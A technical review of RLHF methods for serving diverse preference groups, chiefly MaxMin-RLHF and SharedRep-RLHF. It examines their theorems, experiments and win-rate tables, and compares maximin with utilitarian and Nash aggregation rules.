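MaxMin-RLHF does not need the group labels that Zhong and colleagues assume, only a record of which comparisons came from the same person. It finds the groups by expectation-maximization. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. The algorithm assigns each annotator to the reward model that makes that person's choices most probable, then refits each model on its own annotators' comparisons. It repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. For example, with two groups, suppose an annotator made three choices, to which one reward model gives probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 and the other gives 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5. The products are 0.336 and 0.09, so the annotator joins the first group.

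This would not work on anonymous comparisons. If answer A wins 60% of the time, either everyone chooses it with probability 0.6 or 60% of people always choose it. Distinguishing these cases requires several choices from the same person.

With the group reward models fixed, the algorithm maximizes the lowest group value minus the KL penalty. At each step, it scores the current model's answers under every group's reward model and finds the group with the lowest average. It then updates the model to raise that group's reward, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that keeps each update small. If the averages are 0.2 for group 1 and 0.5 for group 2, the next update uses only group 1's reward. Once group 1 overtakes group 2, the updates switch to group 2's reward, so the final model reflects both groups.

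Choosing the worst-off group means comparing scores from separately fitted reward models, whose zero points are arbitrary. If one model's scores center on 5 and the other's on 1, the algorithm will keep optimizing for the second group even if the first dislikes the answers. The published algorithm does not put the scores on a common scale, so which group counts as worst-off may depend partly on how the fitting turned out.

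Chakraborty and colleagues illustrate maximin with a vehicle that distributes goods on a grid of 16 squares. Two groups live on different squares, and each gets a reward only if the vehicle reaches its square. If a route skips either group, the lowest group reward is zero, however large the other group's reward, so maximin chooses a route that visits both. If each group's reward counts only once, that route also has the highest average, which the utilitarian rule maximizes, and the highest product, which the Nash rule maximizes. The example shows that serving both groups is better than serving one, but it does not distinguish maximin from the other two rules.

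### The "impossibility" theorem

The paper's main theoretical result is what it calls an impossibility theorem for tuning with a single reward model. Let $F_u(\pi)$ be group $u$'s value minus the KL penalty, and let $\pi_u$ be the model that maximizes it. The alignment gap is what the group loses when it has to use another model:

$$\text{gap}_u(\pi) = F_u(\pi_u) - F_u(\pi).$$

For the model tuned on a pooled reward model, the revised version of the paper gives the lower bound

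$$\text{gap}_u(\pi_{\text{pooled}}) \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda}{64\,\beta^2 L D^2}\; \epsilon_u\,(1-\eta_u).$$

Here $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the feedback and $\epsilon_u$ measures how distinctive its preferences are. With two groups, $\epsilon_u$ is the distance between their choice probabilities, so if one group chooses A over B 90% of the time and the other 40%, $\epsilon_u$ is 0.5. The other constants describe the features that determine rewards ($\lambda$ and $D$) and how unlikely the least likely answer can be ($L$). Chakraborty and colleagues do not estimate these for any language model, so the theorem shows that a gap exists but not how large it is. In a population split 80/20, the bound is positive for both groups and four times as high for the minority.

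In the conference proceedings version, Chakraborty and colleagues base a different bound on a group's average distance from all the groups, weighted by their shares. The proof treats this average as equal to the group's distance from the pooled preferences, but it is only an upper limit on that distance. Suppose three equally large groups choose A over B 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. The pooled probability is 50%, which matches the middle group, yet this bound implies a mismatch. The revised version avoids the error by requiring that the group be farther from some other group than any remaining group is, which excludes the middle group. A distinctive group can therefore do well under pooling if its preferences lie between those of the others.

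The revised proof still contains a slip. It bounds the squared mismatch between the pooled and group reward models but doesn't square the factor $\epsilon_u(1-\eta_u)$ in the bound. With a distance $\epsilon_u$ of 0.5 and a share $\eta_u$ of 20%, the correct factor is 0.16, not 0.4. The gap is still positive, but its lower bound shrinks faster as groups become more alike. The proof also assumes that the pooled reward model can match the blended choice probabilities exactly, which a Bradley-Terry model generally cannot do with three or more answers.

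Even with these repairs, the theorem does not favor maximin, because it compares the pooled model with a model made for one group alone. Whenever two groups have different ideal models, any single model, including the maximin model, leaves a gap for at least one of them.

The theorem also does not rule out serving groups fairly with a single reward function. If the developer can choose any policy, a standard minimax argument shows that the maximin optimum is also the optimum for some fixed weighted average of the groups' rewards. For two groups, a mixture such as 35% of one reward and 65% of the other would give the same model as maximin. The problem with pooling is that it blends the groups' choice probabilities in proportion to how much data each supplies. A developer could in principle tune on the correctly weighted average instead, but finding the weights requires knowing the groups'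 separate rewards.

### Short and positive film reviews

The smaller experiment used GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with prompts from IMDb film reviews. A formula defined each simulated group's preferences. The majority, with 80% of the data, preferred whichever of two reviews a sentiment classifier rated more positive. The minority, with 20%, preferred the shorter review. The researchers first trained GPT-2 on ordinary reviews, then tuned it with either the pooled reward model or MaxMin-RLHF, and scored the resulting reviews for sentiment and length.

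Chakraborty and colleagues present the results as charts of score distributions and averages. Pooled tuning produced reviews that were strongly positive but longer than the minority wanted, while maximin tuning produced positive, concise ones. The paper describes both methods as using the same 80/20 dataset, so the difference here cannot be explained by only the baseline having unbalanced data.

A short calculation shows why pooling neglected brevity. If each group ignores the other's criterion, as the paper's charts suggest, then between two equally positive reviews the minority always picks the shorter one and the majority picks at random, so the shorter review wins 60% of pooled comparisons. Between two equally long reviews, the more positive one wins 90%. In log-odds, these are about 0.4 and 2.2, so the comparisons used to train the pooled reward model still favor short reviews, but they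 favor positive ones about five times as strongly.

The two groups in this experiment have different but compatible preferences. A review can be both short and positive, and the minority can get what it wants with little loss to the majority. The utilitarian and Nash rules would probably have picked similar reviews, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when a gain for one group is a loss for another.

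### Simulated users with opposite tastes

The larger experiment has sharper disagreements. It used Tulu2-7B, an instruction-tuned model with seven billion parameters, and GPT-4 in the role of the annotators. Each simulated group had an instruction that told GPT-4 which answers to prefer, and the researchers paired the groups as opposites:

- answers that an elementary school student could easily understand, against answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand;
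- concise answers, against very informative ones that leave out no background;
- friendly, witty answers, against unfriendly ones.

Each group had 40 simulated users, 30 for training and 10 for testing. The researchers used 10,000 prompts from the instruction dataset GPT4-Alpaca to collect comparisons and tune the models. For MaxMin-RLHF, they mixed the 60 training users from two opposing groups and ran the clustering procedure with the number of groups set to two. After the fourth round, it had sorted every user correctly. This was a fairly easy test because everyone in a group followed the same instruction and the procedure was given the correct number of groups. Real annotators with similar overall views may still disagree about many answers.

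The researchers also trained single reward models on the first pair with different ratios of users. Below, "simple" means the group that wants elementary-school answers, which is the majority in the unequal mixtures, and "expert" means the group that wants PhD-level answers. The table gives the share of test comparisons in which the reward model scored each group's preferred answer higher.

| Simple to expert users | Expert (minority) | Simple (majority) | Both groups |
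|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.704 | 0.668 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.488 | 0.728 | 0.608 |
| 6:1 | 0.452 | 0.724 | 0.588 |
| 10:1 | 0.420 | 0.716 | 0.568 |

Accuracy for the minority falls from 0.704 to 0.420, which is below chance. About three quarters of the drop occurs as the majority-to-minority ratio goes from 1:1 to 2:1. The majority's accuracy rises at 2:1 and then hardly changes, so a modest imbalance was enough to bias the reward model toward the larger group.

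The combined figures are simple averages of the other two columns, so the groups counted equally in the test even when they did not in the training data. If the test had also had ten majority comparisons for every minority one, overall accuracy at 10:1 would have been about 0.689, slightly higher than the balanced model's 0.686. A developer who measures accuracy only on data with the same imbalance could miss the problem.

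In the balanced row, one reward model agrees about 70% of the time with each of two groups given opposite instructions. This is possible if the groups prefer the same answer in many comparisons. If both groups judged the same test pairs, the accuracies of 0.668 and 0.704 imply that they agreed on at least 37% of them, perhaps because one answer was plainly better.

### The win rates

In the final test, each tuned model answered 50 prompts from the Koala evaluation, a prompt set for testing chat models. GPT-4 compared the answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B according to each group's preferences. A win rate above 50% means tuning improved the answers for that group. The pooled rows differ in the ratio of users from each group whose preferences were used to train the reward model. Where the ratio is unequal, the second group in each pair is the minority.

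| Model | Simple | Expert | Concise | Informative | Friendly | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 57.50 | 60.00 | 54.50 | 56.00 | 57.78 | 55.56 |
| Pooled, 1:1 | 56.00 | 51.97 | 53.73 | 54.00 | 55.85 | 52.62 |
| Pooled, 2:1 | 57.78 | 44.00 | 55.55 | 51.72 | 55.56 | 48.89 |
| Pooled, 6:1 | 54.81 | 48.00 | 52.14 | 49.40 | 58.06 | 46.67 |
| Pooled, 10:1 | 55.11 | 45.08 | 53.96 | 45.98 | 56.00 | 45.00 |

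At 10:1, the minority's win rate under pooling is between 45% and 46% in all three pairs, so by this measure preference tuning left the minority with worse answers than the untuned model gave. The win rate falls steadily as the minority's share shrinks for the informative and unfriendly groups. For the expert group, it was lower at 2:1 than at 6:1 or 10:1, so a group's win rate does not always fall with its share.

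Moving from the balanced mixture to 10:1 did not clearly help the majority. Its win rate changed by −0.9, +0.2 and +0.2 points, while the minority's fell by 7 to 8 points. Maximin did little harm to the majority. In each pair, one of the unbalanced pooled models had a higher majority win rate than maximin, but by about one point at most.

### Separating the rule from the data

The maximin model was tuned only on balanced data. Chakraborty and colleagues report that its 60 users were split evenly between the two groups, and the appendix adds the users' instructions and the clustering results but no maximin run on unbalanced data. Each results table compares one maximin row with four pooled rows, at group ratios of 1:1, 2:1, 6:1 and 10:1. Only the 1:1 comparison isolates the tuning method, because the other three pooled rows also differ from the maximin row in training data. The tables therefore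 don't show that maximin protects minorities as their share of the data shrinks, although the paper describes them that way.

The minority's disadvantage at 10:1 has two parts: the difference between maximin and pooling on balanced data, and how much worse pooling does when its data become unbalanced.

| Group | Maximin over pooled 1:1 | Pooled 1:1 over pooled 10:1 | Maximin over pooled 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
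| Expert | 8.03 | 6.89 | 14.92 |
| Informative | 2.00 | 8.02 | 10.02 |
| Unfriendly | 2.94 | 7.62 | 10.56 |

At 10:1, the change in the data accounts for about 63% of the difference averaged over the three pairs, and for 80% in the informative group. The like-for-like gain is sizable only for the expert group. With 50 test prompts, a difference of two points corresponds to roughly one answer being judged differently.

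The ratios may also have changed the amount of data. With 30 training users per group, a 10:1 mixture could contain at most 30 users from the majority and 3 from the minority, for a total of 33, compared with 60 for the maximin model. The paper does not give the number of users or comparisons at each ratio, so having less data might explain some of the pooled models' decline in performance.

In the first version of the paper, Chakraborty and colleagues claimed that maximin improved the minority's win rate by over 33% without harming the majority. This matches the expert group's relative gain at 10:1, where its win rate rose 33.1%, from 45.08 to 60.00. The minority gains for the other two pairs at that ratio were smaller, at 22% and 23%. Against balanced pooling, the three gains are 15%, 4% and 6%. They also claimed an average improvement of more than 16%, but the published averages at 10:1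 give 17% for the first pair and only 11% and 12% for the others. The abstract of the conference version does not include these percentages.

Once the clustering step has identified the groups, a developer could also reduce the imbalance without maximin, by pooling the groups with equal weights. The balanced pooled row suggests what this might achieve, although reweighting three users cannot supply the variety of thirty. Maximin would have the same shortage of data, because it would have to fit the minority's reward model to those three users. The experiment does not show how well either method would work with so few minority users.

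### The missing utilitarian and Nash models

Balanced data has no statistical minority, so the natural test of maximin is whether it improves the worst-off group, whichever that is. The lowest win rate in each pair rises by 5.5 points (from 51.97 to 57.50), 0.8 points (from 53.73 to 54.50) and 2.9 points (from 52.62 to 55.56). These gains are consistent with the rule's purpose, but they are indirect evidence because the algorithm maximizes the lowest score from the reward models, not the lowest win rate.

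The better-off groups improved as well. Compared with balanced pooling, maximin raised the win rates of the simple, concise and friendly groups by 1.5, 0.8 and 1.9 points. Every group in the experiment did better, so maximin did more than shift benefits from one group to another.

If opposing groups disagreed about every pair of answers, their win rates against the untuned model would add up to 100%. Under pooling at 10:1 they add up to between 100% and 101%, so the minority's losses almost cancel the majority's gains. Balanced pooling brings the sum to about 108%, and maximin to between 110% and 118%. The maximin model evidently produced more answers that both groups preferred to the untuned model's.

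One possible explanation is that separate reward models gave a clearer training signal than one model fitted to contradictory choices. Where two groups disagree equally strongly, their comparisons cancel out in the pooled data and leave little for the language model to learn from. The maximin model may also have moved farther from the starting model during tuning, which can't be ruled out because the paper does not report the KL divergence of either model. Chance may also account for some of the smaller differences.

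It is also unclear whether the win rates describe the same answers for both groups, because the paper does not specify whether the tuned model saw a group's instruction when it answered the test prompts. The instructions for the simulated users begin with "Generate/Choose a response", which suggests that they could be used both to write answers and to judge them. If the model did see them, it could have written simple answers for one group and technical ones for the other. The win rates would then partly measure how well it follows instructions, and high scores for both groups would not require any compromise.

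MaxMin-RLHF differs from pooled tuning both in fitting a reward model to each group and in combining these models by the maximin rule. The experiment has no model that makes only the first change. The researchers could have built one by tuning on the average of the same two reward models, which is the utilitarian rule with equal group weights. They could also have built a Nash model by maximizing the product of the group values, given a suitable zero point. If the utilitarian model had matched maximin for the worst-off group, the improvement over pooled tuning would be due to learning the groups' preferences separately. If it had served that group worse, the difference would measure the maximin rule's contribution.

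## Maximin tuning when the minority supplies few labels

Chakraborty and colleagues tuned their maximin Tulu2-7B models on equal numbers of users from each group, so their experiment could not test what happens when a minority supplies few comparisons. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, varied the minority's share from 1% to 20% and found that maximin tuning often serves the minority badly when that share is small. Their remedy, also called SharedRep-RLHF, fits the groups' reward models jointly so that the minority's model can also learn from the majority's comparisons. On film reviews, it raised the minority's score at every share tested. On arithmetic problems, it helped at shares up to 10% but did worse than ordinary maximin at 15% and 20%.

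### How scarce labels defeat the rule

The maximin algorithm works with estimated group values, and a reward model fitted to few comparisons can get these wrong in two ways.

A reward model trained on few labels can rank answers wrongly. Suppose a minority wants short reviews and labels 20 pairs, and in 15 of them the shorter review happens to contain an exclamation mark. The reward model may then learn to reward exclamation marks as well as brevity. As long as the minority has the lowest estimated value, maximin takes every update from this model, so the policy learns to use more exclamation marks, which nobody asked for.

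A reward model can also score every answer too high or too low, and the algorithm may then favor the wrong group. When two groups' interests conflict, tuning tends to settle where their estimated values are equal. If the minority's model scores 0.3 too high and both estimates are 0.7, the minority's true value is only 0.4. If the model scores 0.3 too low, the algorithm keeps favoring the minority even after the minority's true value exceeds the majority's.

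More labels reduce the first error but may not fix the second, because comparisons don't determine each group's zero point. In the AAAI 2026 version of their paper, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) acknowledge this and assume that every reward is a weighted sum of known features with no added constant. An answer whose features were all zero would then be worth zero to every group. This convention makes the groups' values comparable, but the annotators' choices cannot confirm that it is right.

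### Sharing features between groups

Ordinary maximin tuning estimates each group's weights $\theta_u$ on the $d$ answer features separately. SharedRep-RLHF instead adopts the low-rank structure that Zhong and colleagues assume, $\theta_u = B\,w_u$. Comparisons from all groups train the shared layer $B$, which has $K$ traits, and each group has its own weights $w_u$ on those traits. In SharedRep-RLHF, the weights $w_u$ are non-negative and sum to one. The tuning step is still maximin, with an added penalty for answers that the comparisons cover poorly.

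Let $N$ be the total number of comparisons and $N_u$ the number from group $u$. Leaving out constants and a regularization term, Mukherjee and colleagues bound the error in a group's estimated weights by

$$\text{separate: } \sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{N_u}}, \qquad \text{shared: } \sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{N}} .$$

For a group with 1% of the comparisons, the first expression is ten times the second. At 20% it is 2.2 times as large.

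The shared bound is too optimistic because it does not depend on $N_u$. It implies that a group with a single comparison gets as accurate a reward model as the majority. Even a developer who knew every shared trait exactly could not learn from one comparison how much a group cares about each. The proof bounds the total error over all groups, measuring each group's error on its own comparisons, but then applies that bound to each group as if everyone's comparisons had tested its weights. Zhong and colleagues' bound does depend on the number of comparisons from the smallest group. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, derive a similar dependence for models that may give different groups different answers. In their guarantee, the number of users required is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share, so it is 20 times as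 large when that share is 1% as when it is 20%.

The experiments also had only two groups, and the number of traits, $K$, was 2 or 16. With at least as many traits as groups, the shared layer can use one trait for each group and so reproduce any pair of separate reward models. The best-fitting shared model is therefore the same as the best-fitting separate ones, and any advantage from sharing must come from how training proceeds before it reaches the best fit.

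One plausible explanation is that the minority's separate model barely trained. If each of the 25,000 reviews in IMDb's training set supplied one comparison, a 1% minority had about 250. That is less than one batch of 512, so five passes over the minority's data would have given its reward model only five updates. The shared layer also receives the majority's updates, which push the minority's model toward traits that matter to the majority. This helps when the minority wants the same things. The number of traits, $K$, also affected the results. Using 32 gave the highest minority score on IMDb, although the best fit is the same for every $K$ from 2 upward.

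### The cost of finding the worst-off group

Mukherjee and colleagues also derive how many comparisons are enough for the algorithm to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best maximin objective. Part of the requirement grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, as in ordinary preference tuning. The maximin rule adds a requirement for identifying the worst-off group, which for large gaps grows in proportion to

$$\left(\frac{\log|\mathcal{Y}|+2}{\Delta_{\min}}\right)^4,$$

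where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of possible answers. The gap $\Delta_{\min}$ compares the policies that would be ideal for each group alone under the KL penalty. It is the smallest difference in entropy, a measure of how widely a policy spreads its probability over answers, between the worst-off group's ideal policy and any other group's. Halving the gap requires 16 times as many comparisons, and small gaps add a logarithmic factor on top. For answers of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, $\log|\mathcal{Y}|$ is about 1,080 and its fourth power exceeds a trillion, so the formula is no guide to how much data a developer should collect.

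The derivation also wrongly assumes that the worst-off group is always the one whose ideal policy has the highest entropy. Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often, group 1 values both at 5, and group 2 values them at 1 and 0. Group 2 is worse off under every policy, but group 1's ideal policy has the higher entropy because group 1 is indifferent between the answers. The error arises because the proof drops a normalizing term that differs between groups.

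If every estimated group value is within $e$ of the truth, the policy with the highest estimated minimum has a true minimum within $2e$ of the best possible. This holds even if the algorithm misidentifies the lowest group, because confusing two groups with nearly equal values has little effect on the minimum. Misidentification does serious harm when one group's estimates are far off, which is more likely when labels are scarce.

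### Film reviews

Mukherjee and colleagues first repeated Chakraborty and colleagues' IMDb experiment, in which the majority wanted positive reviews and the minority wanted concise ones, with different minority shares. The minority's score under maximin tuning fell as its share of the data fell. The two groups' scores were nearly equal only when the minority supplied about 20% of the data, as in the original experiment.

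The main comparison used different groups. Each simulated group's true preferences were defined by a gold reward, a scoring function in which higher is better. The majority's gold reward now depended only on brevity, while the minority's gave 70% weight to positive sentiment and 30% to brevity. Each prompt was the first two to eight tokens of a review, and the policy was a GPT-2 model already trained on IMDb.

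| Minority share | Minority score, maximin | Minority score, SharedRep | Majority score, maximin | Majority score, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.445 | 0.693 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.567 | 0.670 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.592 | 0.767 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.523 | 0.750 |
| Tuned on gold rewards | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.848 | 0.848 |

As the minority's share of the comparisons drops from 20% to 1%, its score falls by 12% under ordinary maximin and by about 5% under SharedRep. Under ordinary maximin, the majority scores lower than the minority at every share, even when it supplies 99% of the comparisons. SharedRep's advantage is therefore larger when measured by the lowest group score, which maximin is meant to maximize, than by the minority's score. At a 1% minority share, the lowest group score is 0.445 under ordinary maximin and 0.687 under SharedRep.

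A shortage of majority labels cannot explain the majority's poor result. Maximin may have kept treating the minority as worst-off and optimizing for the minority's badly fitted reward model, which would have left both groups with poor reviews. The scores are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it, because the paper does not report which group maximin favored during tuning.

Most of the minority's gain under SharedRep appears to have come from brevity, which the majority also wanted, and little from the positive sentiment that set the minority apart. This assumes that both groups' formulas use the same measure of brevity, as the descriptions imply, so that the majority's score is the brevity part of the minority's. At a 1% share, brevity rose by 0.248, which adds 0.074 to the minority's score, out of a total gain of 0.097. Over the four shares, brevity accounts for about 84%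 of the minority's gain. At 20%, the implied sentiment score fell from 0.74 to 0.71.

Mukherjee and colleagues designed the task so that the method could exploit brevity. In the replication with the original groups, where one wanted positivity and the other brevity, they show results only for ordinary maximin. A harder test would use groups with nothing in common, where the majority's comparisons might mislead the minority's reward model.

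On this task, the minority's win rates were 21% to 28% under maximin and 25% to 32% under SharedRep. A policy wins a prompt if its answer gets a higher gold reward than the answer of its opponent, a maximin policy tuned directly on the gold rewards. Matching this opponent would give a win rate of about 50%, so lower figures are expected and do not mean that tuning did harm. The win rates are not comparable with those of Chakraborty and colleagues, whose opponent was an untuned model.

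Average scores and win rates sometimes moved in opposite directions. At a 5% minority share, SharedRep raised the majority's average score from 0.567 to 0.670 but lowered its win rate from 34% to 15%. This can happen if the model tuned with ordinary maximin wrote some very short reviews, which won, and many long ones, which pulled down the average. The paper suggests that the majority's higher win rates under maximin may reflect a bias toward the majority, but its lower average scores under maximin do not support that.

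### Arithmetic problems

The second experiment used the language model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school arithmetic problems. Both simulated groups gave 20% weight to a correct answer. The majority gave the other 80% to brevity, while the minority gave it to Socratic explanation, which uses guiding questions to work through the problem. A GPT-2 model trained on Socratic solutions scored how Socratic each answer was. These groups had less in common than those in the film-review experiment, and their preferences conflicted more sharply because guiding questions make an answer longer.

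| Minority share | Minority score, maximin | Minority score, SharedRep | Minority win rate, maximin | Minority win rate, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.239 | 0.310 | 19.9% | 29.7% |
| 5% | 0.137 | 0.288 | 4.9% | 25.3% |
| 10% | 0.194 | 0.293 | 11.4% | 28.9% |
| 15% | 0.317 | 0.277 | 30.5% | 24.9% |
| 20% | 0.296 | 0.270 | 31.7% | 22.8% |

The policy tuned on gold rewards gave the minority a score of 0.415. SharedRep more than doubled the minority's score at a 5% share, but ordinary maximin gave the minority a higher score at 15% and 20%. The conference text says SharedRep dominates on win rate and reports gains of 9.8 to 20.39 points, but that range covers only the three smallest shares. The longer version says maximin does better for the minority at the larger shares at the majority's expense. That fits the 20% run, where the majority scored 0.522 under maximin and 0.599 under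 SharedRep. At 15%, however, maximin was better for both groups, and the majority scored 0.538 under maximin and 0.530 under SharedRep.

Label scarcity alone does not explain the minority's scores. Under ordinary maximin, the minority scored higher when it supplied 1% of the data than when it supplied 5% or 10%. Under SharedRep, it scored lower at 20% than at 1%. The published error margins, 0.002 to 0.004, are far smaller than these differences, so they probably measure variation among test answers, not among repeated training runs. A single run at each share could easily produce a good or bad reward model by chance.

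The 5% maximin run looks like misidentification. The majority scored 0.687, its highest under ordinary maximin at any share, while the minority scored 0.137, its lowest. An algorithm with accurate estimates would have shifted its updates to the minority long before the gap grew so wide. A badly fitted minority model could also have produced this result if following it happened to shorten answers.

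### Helpful and harmless dialogue

In an appendix, Mukherjee and colleagues report a smaller test on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, using TinyLlama, a chat model with 1.1 billion parameters. The minority cared only about helpfulness, while the majority weighted helpfulness at 30% and harmlessness at 70%. The researchers sampled 10,000 dialogues, so a 1% minority supplied about 100 comparisons.

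Here the majority was the worst-off group. At a 1% minority share, SharedRep raised the minority's average score from −0.038 to 0.017 but lowered the majority's from −0.119 to −0.329. At 10%, the majority's score fell from −0.221 to −0.244. SharedRep therefore did worse by the maximin criterion at both shares, even though the paper presents the minority's improvement as a success. Win rates changed little, with the minority's rising by one or two points and the majority's rising by two points at the 1% share and falling by two at 10%.

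Which group counts as worst-off also depends on the arbitrary zero points of the two public reward models that supplied the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. Adding a large enough constant to every harmlessness score would make the minority worst-off.

### Other remedies for scarce labels

*PAFO* (2026), a paper on personalized reward models, first trains a reward model on everyone's comparisons and then fine-tunes a copy on the minority's. Like SharedRep, this method relies on the majority's preferences as a useful starting point. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) instead groups users with similar preferences, because separate models for each user become unstable when each user supplies few labels.

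Separate reward models can work well if each group has enough data. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026), separating reward learning by preference group raised agreement with one minority's judgments from 41.2% to 68.8% and with another's from 40.3% to 73.1%. The majority gained 7.3 points. It appears to have started at 56.2%, the highest of any group, so it would have ended at 63.5%, the lowest. That matches the remaining gap of 9.6 points between the best- and worst-served groups.

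Another approach is to collect more labels where they are most needed. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, consider a developer who can afford human labels for only some comparisons and uses a language model's predictions for the rest. They measure how accurately the labels represent each user, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and allocate the budget to maximize an isoelastic welfare function of these accuracies. The function's parameter $\rho$ plays the same role as $\alpha$.

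The inequality-averse setting uses $\rho = -5$ and adds 0.5 to each accuracy. A label that would improve two users' accuracy equally then counts about 4.2 times as much for a user at 0.6 as for one at 0.9. The setting also gives double weight to a designated 10% of users. With human labels on 20% of comparisons, it recovered 75% to 86% of the gap in predictive accuracy between policies trained only on the language model's labels and policies trained only on true labels. The "human" labels came from a synthetic dataset. Because the policy learns from comparisons paired with user profiles, it can adapt to each user, so the test does not show how a single compromise policy would perform.

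### Scarce labels under the utilitarian and Nash rules

Mukherjee and colleagues did not tune any utilitarian or Nash policies, so their results can't show whether scarce labels would reduce performance as much under those rules. The predictions below are inferences from the formulas, not experimental results.

The rules differ in how much influence each group's reward model has on the objective when the policy changes slightly. The utilitarian rule uses the group weights directly. Nash divides each group's weight by that group's current value, because it responds to proportional changes in value, and maximin uses only the reward model of the group with the lowest value. Suppose the minority's value is 0.2 and the majority's is 0.8. The table gives the influence of the minority's reward model when the estimates are correct and when that model scores every answer 0.7 too high.

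| Rule | Correct estimates | Minority estimated at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian, weighted by size (1% minority) | 1% | 1% |
| Utilitarian, equal group weights | 50% | 50% |
| Nash, weighted by size (1% minority) | 4% | 1% |
| Nash, equal group weights | 80% | 47% |
| Maximin | 100% | 0% |

If the minority's model ranks answers wrongly, a rule that relies on it more will do more damage. With equal group weights, the harm should be greatest under maximin, smaller under Nash and smallest under the utilitarian rule. If groups are weighted by size, errors in a 1% minority's model hardly affect the utilitarian rule, but only because it gives that minority's preferences almost no weight.

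An error in the overall level does not affect the utilitarian rule, but it reduces the minority's influence under Nash and can remove it under maximin. Nash can still be more error-prone than maximin when one group fares very badly. With two equally weighted groups, this happens when one group's value is more than four times the other's.

The utilitarian rule is sensitive to errors of scale. If too few updates leave the minority's estimated reward gaps at a tenth of their true size, its influence under equal weights falls from 50% to about 9%. Nash would be unaffected if the minority's estimated value shrank by the same factor, but this would no longer hold if a constant were added to keep values positive. A very small dataset can also exaggerate the gaps, because a reward model that already fits a few unanimous choices perfectly can keep widening them. The utilitarian rule would then give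 the minority too much influence, based on very little evidence.

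## Experiments that compare several aggregation rules directly

The maximin experiments on chat answers, film reviews and arithmetic did not include a utilitarian or Nash model for comparison. A cleaner design keeps the groups and reward models fixed and changes only the formula that combines the scores. A few studies from 2025 and 2026 come close to this, but none tunes a model under all three rules. Only one reports worst-group scores for both averaging and a minimum rule, and it finds neither consistently better for the worst-off group.

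### Turning a nonlinear rule into weighted averages

Xiong and Singh start with several models, each tuned for one objective, and look for the best way to mix them. They fine-tuned Llama 2-7B on Anthropic's dialogue data and then used PPO to make separate versions for harmlessness, helpfulness and humor, each with its own public reward model. To mix the versions, they multiply the probabilities that each assigns to an answer:

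$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \prod_i \pi_i(y \mid x)^{\lambda_i}, \qquad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1.$$

The mixture is the optimal model for the weighted average reward $\sum_i \lambda_i r_i$, so a developer can change the weights without further training. The shortcut works only for averages. For other rules, Xiong and Singh define a target set of average rewards $z_i$ that a developer would accept:

$$\Big(\sum_i w_i z_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p} \ge c, \qquad z_i \ge 0, \quad p \le 1.$$

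This is the isoelastic family again, with $p$ in place of $\alpha$, $w_i$ as the importance of each objective and $c$ as a threshold that the developer chooses. Setting $p = 1$ gives the utilitarian rule, $p = 0$ gives Nash, and $p = -\infty$ gives maximin, under which every reward has to reach $c$.

The algorithm then moves the model toward the target set in rounds. Suppose both rewards should reach 0.5, and the current mixture scores 0.1 for harmlessness and 0.4 for helpfulness. The nearest point in the target set is (0.5, 0.5). The gaps are 0.4 and 0.1, so the new weights are 80% for harmlessness and 20% for helpfulness. The algorithm builds the next mixture with these weights, measures its rewards and calculates the new gaps. Each round is therefore an ordinary weighted-average problem. The practical version averages the weights over the rounds. In the experiments, it ran for seven rounds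 and estimated the rewards from 100 training samples.

If no model can reach the threshold, the algorithm minimizes the distance to the target, which is not the same as maximizing the lowest reward. With a threshold of 0.5 for both rewards, a model at (0.1, 0.5) is 0.40 away and one at (0.15, 0.15) is 0.49 away, so the algorithm selects the first, although maximin would select the second. Xiong and Singh prove that with two objectives the lowest reward falls short of the best possible by at most about 2.4 times the error in the threshold. In their maximin tests, the thresholds were 0.5 and 1.5, and the lowest rewards reached only 0.034 and 1.097.

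### What the projection experiments compare

Xiong and Singh ran their method at $p = 0.5$, halfway between the average and Nash, and at $p = -\infty$. They did not run the Nash rule itself.

The cleanest comparison is between the projection method at $p = 0.5$ and a fixed-weight mixture, since both mix the same tuned models. The fixed-weight mixture maximizes the weighted average, as the utilitarian rule would if each objective were a group. The table shows each model's distance from the $p = 0.5$ target, so lower is better. The first weight is for harmlessness and the second for the other objective.

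| Weights | Helpfulness: projection | Helpfulness: fixed | Humor: projection | Humor: fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.9 | 0.229 | 0.808 | 0.335 | 0.337 |
| 0.3, 0.7 | 0.051 | 0.079 | 0.578 | 0.572 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.103 | 0.720 | 0.723 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.067 | 0.800 | 0.630 | 0.722 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.184 | 1.137 | 0.217 | 0.396 |

With helpfulness as the second objective, changing the rule made a large difference at three of the five weightings. With humor, it made almost no difference at the first three weightings. The projection method minimizes the distance reported in the table, while the fixed mixture doesn't take it into account. The table therefore shows that the projection method can reduce this distance, but not that people would prefer the resulting model.

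A third approach applied the $p = 0.5$ formula to each answer's rewards and tuned a model directly on the result. It did worse than the projection method at every weighting, with distances of 0.555 to 1.526 for helpfulness and 1.767 to 2.411 for humor. The formula needs non-negative rewards, so Xiong and Singh replaced negative ones with zero. They suspect that this removed the training signal, because making a bad answer slightly less bad no longer changed its score. A Nash model tuned this way would probably have more trouble, since a single zero makes the product zero however much the other groups gain.

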